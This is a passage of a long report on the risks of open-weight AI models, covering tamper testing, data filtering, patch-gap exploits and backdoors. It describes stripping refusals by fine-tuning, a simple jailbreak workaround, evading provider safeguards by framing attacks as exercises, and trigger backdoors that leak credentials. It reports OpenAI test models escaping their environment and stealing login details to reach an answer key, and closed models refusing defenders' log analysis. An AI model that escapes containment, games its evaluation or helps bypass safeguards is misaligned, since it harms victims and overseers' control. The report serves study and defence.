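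However, the reviewers did not control the threshold. One recommendation was to stop using the test on published procedures as part of the High standard, because it represented real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, saying it provided a unique safety signal and that broader changes to the criteria were outside the scope of the release. The complaint by Özcan and colleagues is therefore fair, because outside experts improved the measurements but OpenAI decided how much danger was acceptable and whether the model had reached that level.

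### After the release

People soon made the first change that OpenAI had simulated, removing the model's refusals, and Özcan and colleagues report hundreds of such versions. These are a small part of the model's use, since Casper and colleagues count more than 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month. They don't show how many people wanted them for harm, or whether anyone has taken the second, more expensive step of training the model on dangerous subjects, which someone could do privately.

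OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems in the models. It promised to publish the confirmed findings as a set of tests that other developers could use. However, OpenAI could not fix copies of the models that people had already downloaded.

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable tests. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing ones. Reflection's small comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 is a partial exception.

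### Proposals for deciding on a release

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance. The description would cover technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI specified its attacker's skill, infrastructure and budget, but not how long the attacker would keep trying.

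A fuller description would also clear up an ambiguity in OpenAI's test. Its biology threshold concerns novices, but the attacker who retrains the model is an expert with millions of dollars. Tse and colleagues connect the two by explaining that a skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model, which an ordinary user then only has to download.

The framework by Tse and colleagues would make worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before any frontier open-weight release. Casper and colleagues likewise consider tampering tests necessary for judging the real risks. Under the framework, auditors would get full access to the weights, and developers would repeat the affected tests after any material change, for example to the training data or the tools a model can use. The developer would then place the model in one of three zones:

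- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, and the developer publishes the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with restrictions. The developer releases the model in stages, gives access to vetted researchers, or offers it as a service while it decides about the weights.
- Red: the model crosses a fixed limit for a particular danger, and the developer suspends the release.

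Because the red limits are fixed, they would prevent the gradual rise in the example above if every developer used them. Under the framework, developers should also check periodically whether small increases have added up. But the amount of testing a model needs still depends on how it compares with the best closed models. Models stronger than those get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while models well below them need only lighter checks.

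That standard has also moved a long way since OpenAI tested gpt-oss. At the time, the company considered o3 far below High in hacking. In September 2026 it placed Astra at Critical, the level above High. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. An open model could be far behind Astra and still exceed the High level that gpt-oss had to stay under. The best open models are closer than that in general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows four of them directly below the top four closed models on Artificial Analysis's index for 1 September.

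The framework is voluntary, and the developer chooses the zone. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards that could eventually become law, with stricter conditions for more capable models and, in high-stakes fields, weights available only to verified users. Such standards would address the case of a company that releases a model that scores 74 while others stop at 70, but only if they applied to developers in every country that produces leading open models.

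## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the filtering of training data

In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3, and said it had filtered material about cyberattacks out of part of the training data. In the company's own test, the model still built working attacks on 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filtering and 33.3% for Kimi K3. Data filtering has worked much better for material about dangerous biology, though mainly in small research models. Developers of open models are interested in it because anyone with the weights can cheaply undo refusal training.

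### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

A model acquires most of its knowledge during pre-training. Refusal training comes later and mainly changes how the model responds, so the knowledge stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

Refusing is a single behavior that applies to many topics, while knowledge consists of many separate facts. Learning one fact does not supply the rest, so to teach them to a model, an attacker has to find or write text that covers them all.

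### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues, who work at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The models differed in whether the researchers had first removed text related to biological threats. The full filter works in three steps:

1. A language model draws up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology.
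2. Software searches every training document for those terms and keeps any document with fewer than two. About 92% of documents pass at this point.
3. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reviews the rest and discards those it rates as too close to the sensitive topics.

The review in the third step used 0.83% as much computing as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. The percentage should fall for larger models, because the computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computing needed for training also depends on the number of parameters. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, the same filter would use about 0.15% as much computing as training (0.83% × 6.9 ÷ 37).

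The strictest version of the filter skips the review and discards every document with two or more of the terms. It removed 8.4% of the pre-training documents. In the last part of training, where the researchers concentrated high-quality and specialist text, it removed 9.4% of documents, compared with 5.0% with the review. The reviewing model therefore classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless, so a filter based on keywords alone discards a lot of ordinary science.

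O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that tend to go with more dangerous knowledge. The original test is easy to game. Always picking the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46%, close to the 50% at which the researchers stopped training their models. So they made two harder versions. For one, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model gets each option separately, and software measures the probability the model assigns to it.

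On the first version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, though a rival method lowered the score further. On the second, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no drop in scores on tests unrelated to biology, which covered 53 academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

### How much retraining the filtering withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the sensitive topics. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pre-training.

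The attack is still small in absolute terms. It took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $70 at the $2 an hour per chip assumed above for other models, and the text it used was less than 0.06% of the amount the models had trained on. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good data is the greater obstacle. The WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts. That expense is much less of an obstacle to later attackers, who could download the finished data set or the retrained model if somebody published it.

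The effect of filtering also lasted through harmless fine-tuning. The filtered models' scores on sensitive biology did not change when the researchers trained them on Wikipedia articles. This is useful because most people who fine-tune an open model don't want to make it dangerous and may not notice if they do so by accident.

Filtering failed mainly when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. A model with a search tool could make up for missing knowledge in the same way.

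O'Brien and colleagues reply that if someone can find the right document with a search tool, a language model adds little, because the person could read the document themselves. This is only partly convincing, since a beginner may not know which document to look for or understand it, and a model can help with both. But a model that knows no virology may also be bad at finding the right documents. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts find answers online better than beginners do, but know of no direct test of whether the same holds for large language models.

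The experiment also provides little evidence of how filtering would affect a leading model. The researchers' models could not hold a conversation or use tools, they were weaker than other open models of their size, and the tests of their biology knowledge were all multiple-choice.

### Why filtering did little in gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered some biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, with little visible effect. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of a filter matter a lot, but they cannot say which ones went wrong. Developers rarely disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to remove it.

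Model size may be part of the explanation. The larger gpt-oss model has 17 times as many parameters as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained, and larger models can often learn a fact from fewer examples. Suppose 10,000 documents cover a dangerous topic and a filter catches 95% of them. The remaining 500 might be too few for a small model to learn from but enough for a large one. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

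OpenAI also used a tougher test, giving its altered copy extra biology training and a web browser. That resembles the one attack that defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*, in which the researchers fine-tuned a model and gave it the relevant text. The two results are compatible because filtering may keep a model from producing the filtered information from memory and still do little to stop a skilled attacker who retrains it and connects it to the internet.

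### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 41% for Mistral Large 4. Moonshot began offering the model as a service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November.

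Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at hacking as this training grew. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced the improvement to security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming material. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but rewarding a model for solving security tasks is fairly close to doing so.

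The company then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

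| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filtering | 90.5% |

The share of the improvement over Kimi K3 that filtering removed was:

$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{9.5}{57.2} \approx 0.17$$

Filtering thus removed about a sixth of the gain. It doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker could offset some of that with more attempts. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, a success rate of 81% in three attempts would mean 42.5% per attempt. Five attempts would then succeed 94% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the unfiltered version in three. In practice, some tasks are probably beyond the model regardless of the number of attempts, so extra attempts would help less than this.

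These percentages apply only to the flaws Moonshot chose. Kimi K3 solved a third of these tasks, but it never achieved arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 browser flaws that UK AISI and CAISI used.

Moonshot also started from Kimi K3, which had already finished pre-training, so the new model kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the start of pre-training. A developer that wanted the same protection would have to pay for pre-training again.

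Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company says Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

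Filtering left Kimi K3.1 Pro 4.7 points behind DeepSeek's open model, which the unfiltered version would have beaten by 4.8. But Moonshot's rule, like OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with its rivals, allows a more capable model whenever a competitor releases a stronger one. Moonshot also compares its model with closed ones, which have deployment safeguards that open weights lack.

Outside researchers have tested the model's refusals since the weights were released. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they used a simple workaround. This makes the filtering more important, since little else limits what users can get the model to do. Researchers could test the filtering by fine-tuning the published weights on security tasks and measuring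 how quickly the score returns to 90.5%.

### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works best against precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. Much of the biology they removed fits that description. A model is unlikely to infer which mutations researchers observed in a particular virus unless they appear in its training data, and few documents outside virology mention them.

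Attacking software depends more on general skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read code, follow what happens in the computer's memory, form a theory about what will break and revise it when the attempt fails. Programmers use much the same skills to fix bugs. A developer could delete every document about hacking and still teach the model most of these skills through ordinary programming data, which it cannot remove without ruining the product. Most of the improvement remained after Moonshot removed the security material, which fits this account but does not prove it, because Moonshot may have missed some of that material.

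Hacking ability may also be easier to restore than knowledge of biology. To teach a model biology, an attacker needs accurate text, and only a laboratory can confirm that a new method works. A computer can immediately check whether a hacking attempt succeeded. An attacker could therefore use reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did for R1, and have the model practice on flawed programs without any written instructions. OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss and found it harder than it sounds.

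Filtering out hacking data also hinders legitimate users more than filtering out virology data does, because a company that uses an open model to look for flaws in its own software needs nearly the same capabilities as an attacker. Some biologists would miss the virology data, but most users of a general-purpose model never ask about virology.

Filtering is a poor way to change a model's general behaviour, even outside hacking. Other researchers found that removing toxic and harmful text from training data sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate. One explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues partly accept, is that a model must have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. They suspect this applies to tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime, which require no precise knowledge.

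### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Filtering is one of five areas in which Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical problems for the safety of open models. Their list gives a good idea of how much remains unsettled:

| Area | Problems | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | Can dangerous abilities emerge from harmless data? |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | 3 | Can a model resist using harmful information that someone gives it? |
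| Testing altered models | 4 | Which alterations should a worst-case test include? |
| Releasing in stages | 3 | Can a developer publish part of a model and keep the rest secure? |
| Tracing models after release | 3 | Which model is this, and how has someone changed it? |

Unlearning alters a finished model so that it loses particular knowledge, which saves the developer from having to repeat pre-training. One such method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that text on a forbidden topic disrupts its internal calculations, while other text leaves them unchanged. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering as long as nobody altered the weights. It also stopped the model from using dangerous information in the prompt, which filtering could not do. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles was enough to make it fail.

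Using the two methods together gave the best overall protection, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and text in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach a model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the sensitive documents to include errors, and added the rewritten documents to the last part of the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the model's score on the sensitive questions. The researchers suspect that text resembling real biology made the model better at guessing.

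Some tamper-resistant training methods train the model against simulated attacks on its safeguards. Their developers often report that the safeguards survive training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the safeguards, the best last only several hundred training steps, probably because each method prepares the model for a narrow range of attacks and outsiders try different ones. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Most tests have covered only fine-tuning, but people can alter a model in other ways, such as by deleting parameters or merging it with another model.

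### Modular training

Anthropic and AE Studio, a software company that also researches AI safety, have worked on modular training, which aims to collect dangerous knowledge in a separate group of parameters. The developer could then delete those parameters before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted users. With filtering, the developer would have to train two models to offer both versions.

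Mixtral shows that having separate experts does not make a model separate its knowledge by subject, so the training method has to do this. The hard part is preventing copies of the knowledge from forming elsewhere in the model. Testing modular training therefore requires the kind of attack O'Brien and colleagues used. Researchers would fine-tune the model after deleting a module and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. Hacking ability would probably be hard to remove this way too, because if it comes largely from general programming skill, deleting a security module would leave much of it behind.

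### Releasing a model in stages

Casper and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a developer watches how people use the model through its own service before publishing the weights.

Several technical arrangements fall between a closed service and open weights, but all have serious drawbacks. In a split deployment, users download some of the model's layers and the developer keeps the others. Every new token requires an exchange between the user's computer and the developer's, which slows the model down. Attackers have also found it easy to reconstruct the missing part when it was small. Another idea is to lock the model to approved chips, which few people would have. A third is to publish the model in encrypted form, so that people can run it only with the developer's help. Current methods can do this for models with tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly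 three trillion.

The simple delays that developers have used were short. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service for 11 days before publishing the weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12. Mistral waited 23 days with Large 4. According to Axios, Z.ai said when it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. A few weeks may be enough to find an obvious fault, but they add little to a lag of four to eight months.

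These periods may also be too short for outsiders to contribute. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine published their test of Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals on 9 November, 17 days after the model became available and five days after its weights became available.

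## GLM-5.3 and the use of open models in cyberattack and defence

Moonshot took security tasks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 hacking tasks to practise on and published its weights in late August 2026. Two months later Epoch AI showed that the model could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

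Most documented criminal use of AI still involves closed models, partly because people can observe it there. Companies also defend themselves with open models. Whether they gain more than attackers depends heavily on how quickly fixes reach users.

### How good GLM-5.3 is at hacking

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2's base model much more post-training, which Axios reports included hacking practice in controlled environments. Z.ai reported that the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The benchmark is a set of 41 browser flaws that British and American testers had used on Kimi K3.

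Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the model built 50 complete attacks in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. This difference could easily be due to chance. Kimi K3, whose weights were released a month before GLM-5.3's, completed none. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in warning about open models, but Z.ai's own score is consistent with Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview perform similarly, since CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%.

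### The Firefox experiment

Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so the code that fixes a security flaw appears online before users receive the update. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap. Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements so that they attract less attention. Someone who recognises one can still work out the original flaw and attack people who don't have the update yet. Researchers have known about the patch gap for decades, but exploiting it used to take rare skill and fast work.

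Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, asked whether a widely available open model could now do that work. They designed the experiment to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, gives more detail from their full report:

1. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a Firefox release, a few simple tools and only the information that was public on the day of that release.
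2. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version. After this first instruction it worked without help, and chose for itself which flaws to use.
3. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded.
4. Each attempt could last up to 48 hours.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Its fastest success took about 12 hours. A real attacker could have used the same method to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Firefox has about 200 million users.

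A single flaw was often not enough. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 used an upcoming fix to gain some control inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file. It diagnosed crashes, gave up on approaches that failed and added stages until the page worked. Against the most recent releases, it also needed an unpublished flaw, which it found by itself in every attempt. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

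Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through commercial services, including Z.ai's own, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. They had described the task as a security exercise, and any attacker could do the same. An attacker would therefore not have needed to remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, or even to download the weights.

### Limits of the experiment

The $1,000 is the computing cost of one successful attack after the preparation was done. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. An attacker would need some, but not all, of that preparation, so the first attack would cost more than later ones. The researchers also supplied the strategy of looking for unreleased fixes, which is a small advantage because the strategy is well known.

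Six successes out of six are less impressive than they look, because successive versions of a browser share most of their code and the latest attacks all used the same unpublished flaw. Now that Mozilla has fixed that flaw, Ament and colleagues expect such attacks on Firefox to be harder.

The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, on which Epoch AI also spent around $100,000. Ament and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. Anthropic's researchers got further, though they had an easier starting point. They gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, including one recently disclosed in Chrome, and it combined them into a working attack. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40.

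Closed models could do similar work earlier. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted successes per fix, while GLM-5.3 could choose whichever fixes looked most useful. Unlike GLM-5.3, Mythos Preview can be used only with Anthropic's permission.

### Getting fixes to users sooner

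The patch gap has two parts. The first lasts from the publication of a fix until the release that contains it, and the second from that release until a user installs it. The times below come from Ament and colleagues, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, SecurityWeek and Digital Today, which cites Google's *M-Trends 2026* report.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 builds a Firefox attack | 12 to 48 hours |
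| Criminals attack a newly disclosed flaw in Marimo, a programming tool | under 10 hours |
| Criminals attack a newly disclosed flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents | 20 hours |
| A published Firefox fix reaches a release (median of the fixes Anthropic studied) | 19 days |
| A Windows update reaches 90% of a company's managed computers | 7 days |
| Those computers restart by force to finish the update | day 11 |
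| Companies repair flaws in business software | many weeks or months |

If a fix is public for 19 days before its release and an attacker needs two days to develop an exploit, even users who update immediately are exposed for 17 days. An attacker who needs only 12 hours extends this to 18.5 days. If Mozilla shortens the wait to seven days, exposure to the slower attacker falls to five days. In this example, the shorter wait reduces exposure by 12 days, more than the 1.5 days added by the faster attacker.

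Firefox has followed a faster release cycle since September 2026 (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). Firefox and Chrome now update every week. Ament and colleagues think weekly updates may still be too slow, and advise developers to keep fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship. Mozilla cannot release fixes immediately because a browser needs several days of testing first.

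Mozilla is also trying to make each published fix less useful to attackers. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that it has resumed keeping its regression tests secret until the fix ships. These tests check that an old flaw has not returned, so they can reveal how to trigger it. Mozilla also plans to publish fixes for different layers of defence at different times. An attacker usually has to take over the process that displays a web page and then escape the sandbox that confines it. Thomas explains in *Pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that staggering the fixes would give someone who works out the first flaw fewer clues to the second.

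Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of exploiting a flaw whose fix is visible, and a 20% chance of finding an unknown flaw in the other layer. If both fixes are visible, the chance of a complete attack is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If only one is visible, the chance is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. The plan depends on that 20% staying low. GLM-5.3 found the unpublished flaw it needed in every attempt on the latest Firefox releases, so for that flaw the figure was close to 100%. Mozilla also has to keep finding such flaws before attackers do. It has not announced when the new schedule will begin.

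Keeping source code secret offers less protection than it once did. Microsoft does not publish Windows source code, but Mythos Preview compared compiled versions and built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes. SecurityWeek reports that it finished all eight within 18 hours, before any computer in a typical company would have received the update. Epoch AI has not tested open models on this task but expects them to improve at it. According to Cornelißen, Epoch AI's researchers worry most about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months.

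### What criminals are known to have done

*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, concludes that most documented criminal activity has used closed models. Anthropic, for example, described customers using its models to develop malware and steal login details, and OpenAI disrupted a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance and investment scams. A Tech Policy Press article that calls for government risk reviews to include open models concedes that closed ones were used in some of the most disturbing incidents.

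Less has been documented about the misuse of open models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks reported criminal chatbots built on Mixtral. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a consultant at GuidePoint Security described hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. These discussions show interest among criminals but don't establish that they used the model in an attack.

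Open image generators have a clearer record of harm, including the sexual images of real people that Kapoor and colleagues examined. This may be partly because the images circulate, so victims and investigators can find them even when someone made them on a private computer. A fraudulent email written by an open model is harder to identify as such because it looks like any other email.

The same difficulty affects the comparison between open and closed language models. Anthropic and OpenAI publish what they find in their customers' traffic, but there is no equivalent source for models on private servers. Suppose criminals carry out 500 operations with closed models and 500 with open ones. If developers detect and report 10% of the closed-model operations, and investigators identify the model in 1% of the open-model operations, the public record will contain 50 closed-model cases and 5 open-model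 cases. Closed models would then account for 91% of known cases, even though criminals used them in only half of all the operations.

Criminals may also have preferred closed models because these were much better at hacking until recently, and a subscription is easier to manage than a server. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only a few weeks when RUSI published its commentary, so the record mostly covers a period when open models were weaker. It is poor evidence about what criminals will use next, and it supports neither the view that open models are harmless nor the view that criminals already rely on them.

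Better evidence would have to come from seized computers, leaked conversations or informants. Police can ask the developer of a closed model for a suspect's records, but if the suspect ran an open model at home, they need the computer itself. RUSI argues that Britain should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open models before the use of these models in serious crime becomes routine.

### Hugging Face's investigation

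The best-documented defensive use of an open model came after closed models attacked Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack, with their refusals reduced. The models left the test environment and looked for the answers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how they stole login details on one of Hugging Face's servers and reached the database that held the answer key. OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July.

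Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion. Its security team then tried to analyse the attack logs with Claude Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). The logs contained live attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. According to The Record, the company complained that usage rules had held up its investigators but not the attacker.

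Running the model in-house also kept the working login details referred to in the logs within the company's systems, as ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* points out. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack and reconstruct it with open models when the two companies made contact.

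Developers of closed models can fix part of this problem. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations its models without the restrictive filters. A company that joins such a programme before an attack can avoid losing time to refusals. It would still have to send its logs to an outside company and depend on that company's decision about whom to trust, which is a problem when the intruders are that company's own agents.

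This is one case, and Hugging Face was an unusual victim because it specialises in open models and had the hardware and staff to run one at short notice. A hospital or a small manufacturer would probably need to hire someone with both.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Defenders have some lasting advantages. A software company knows its own code and can search it before release. It can also repair a flaw for all its users at once, so an attacker who finds the same flaw later cannot use it. Since February 2026 Mozilla has searched Firefox with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025, according to Antipov. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists a flaw that had been in the browser for 20 years.

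Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that this technology favours defenders, "assuming the defenders can patch, and push those patches out to users quickly". Their conclusion also depends on the supply of serious flaws running low, which has not happened yet. After several generations of leading models had examined Firefox, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more flaws that Mozilla rated critical, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*.

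The number of flaws found is a poor measure of danger, because attackers use only a small share of them. Suppose security databases record 50,000 flaws in a year and attackers use 2%, or 1,000. The next year, AI raises the total to 100,000. If attackers still use 1,000, the share halves and the extra discoveries have done no harm. If the share stays at 2%, attackers are using 2,000 flaws, twice as many as before. A low, stable share is therefore not reassuring unless the change in the total is also known. Changes in record-keeping also affect the total. Mozilla used to group many internally found flaws into one entry and now lists each separately, which is partly why Firefox 159 had 167 entries.

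A small share can also do great damage. According to Hive Security, Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of cases, more than by any other route. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that most attacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet fixed. Companies often have good reasons to delay, because they need to check that an update will not crash their systems, and many updates require them to stop work.

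Browsers, which update themselves, thus come close to meeting Schneier's condition, but much of the software that companies and hospitals run does not. Finding more flaws can make these organisations less safe in the short term, because each published fix also gives attackers a clue to the flaw. Mozilla has already seen signs that GLM-5.3 can exploit some of the flaws that Mozilla fixed after stronger models found them.

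Open models help both attackers and defenders, but the largest known defensive gains have come from closed models that developers gave to selected defenders first. Mozilla credits this early access with letting it find many deep flaws before attackers had similar tools. Z.ai tried something similar before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, working with Chinese security teams to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Only 53 of these were public when Z.ai announced the model, and thousands were still confidential while it notified the projects. Z.ai released the weights two weeks later, which let anyone use the model to look for the undisclosed flaws.

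Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argues in *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* that openness exposes technology to scrutiny and ultimately makes it safer. This is persuasive for small software projects that no closed developer has selected as partners, because their maintainers can now search their own code with a capable model, but less so for people whose routers will not get an update for months. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence, and the evidence is too uneven to settle it.

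### Backdoors and altered copies

People who defend themselves with an open model also have to trust the copy they downloaded, which could contain a backdoor. This is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave only when it encounters a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes two demonstrations. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small Qwen model using a public dataset and one rented graphics card. When the model encountered its trigger while working as a programming agent, it handed over the project's login details. Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

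Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a change. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 100,000<sup>3</sup>, or 10<sup>15</sup>, sequences, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 32 years. These were experiments by researchers, though, and do not show that any widely used model contains a backdoor.

Criminals have used the simpler method of putting malicious software alongside a model. In May 2026 someone uploaded a fake copy of an OpenAI model to Hugging Face, with the original description copied word for word. One of its files installed a program that stole data from Windows computers. Hive Security reports that the copy reached the top of the site's trending list, with more than 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The number of victims is unknown because people may have downloaded the file without running it.

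In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open models. They sort the dangers into 30 types and stress that openness alone does not determine how risky a system is. Their first recommendation is to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves, using a digital signature:

1. The developer runs the model's files through a function that produces a short fingerprint. Changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint completely.
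2. The developer signs the fingerprint with a secret key and publishes the signature.
3. The downloader computes the fingerprint again and uses the developer's public key to check that it matches.

Checking for a valid signature would have exposed the fake OpenAI model. But this check cannot detect a backdoor that the developer added or that came from the training data, which most developers keep private. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs raise this concern about Chinese models in particular, but add that Western open models have security limitations too. Customers of a closed model must also trust its developer, and they cannot examine the weights.

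Microsoft and NVIDIA also warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without affecting its performance. A company that downloads a compressed copy from a stranger may therefore not notice the problem. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend controls outside the model that a company can update quickly, such as filters, access limits and human oversight. The simplest access limit for a programming agent is to keep login details out of its reach, so that a backdoored model like ProjectDiscovery's could not leak them.

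## The United States debate over restricting open weights

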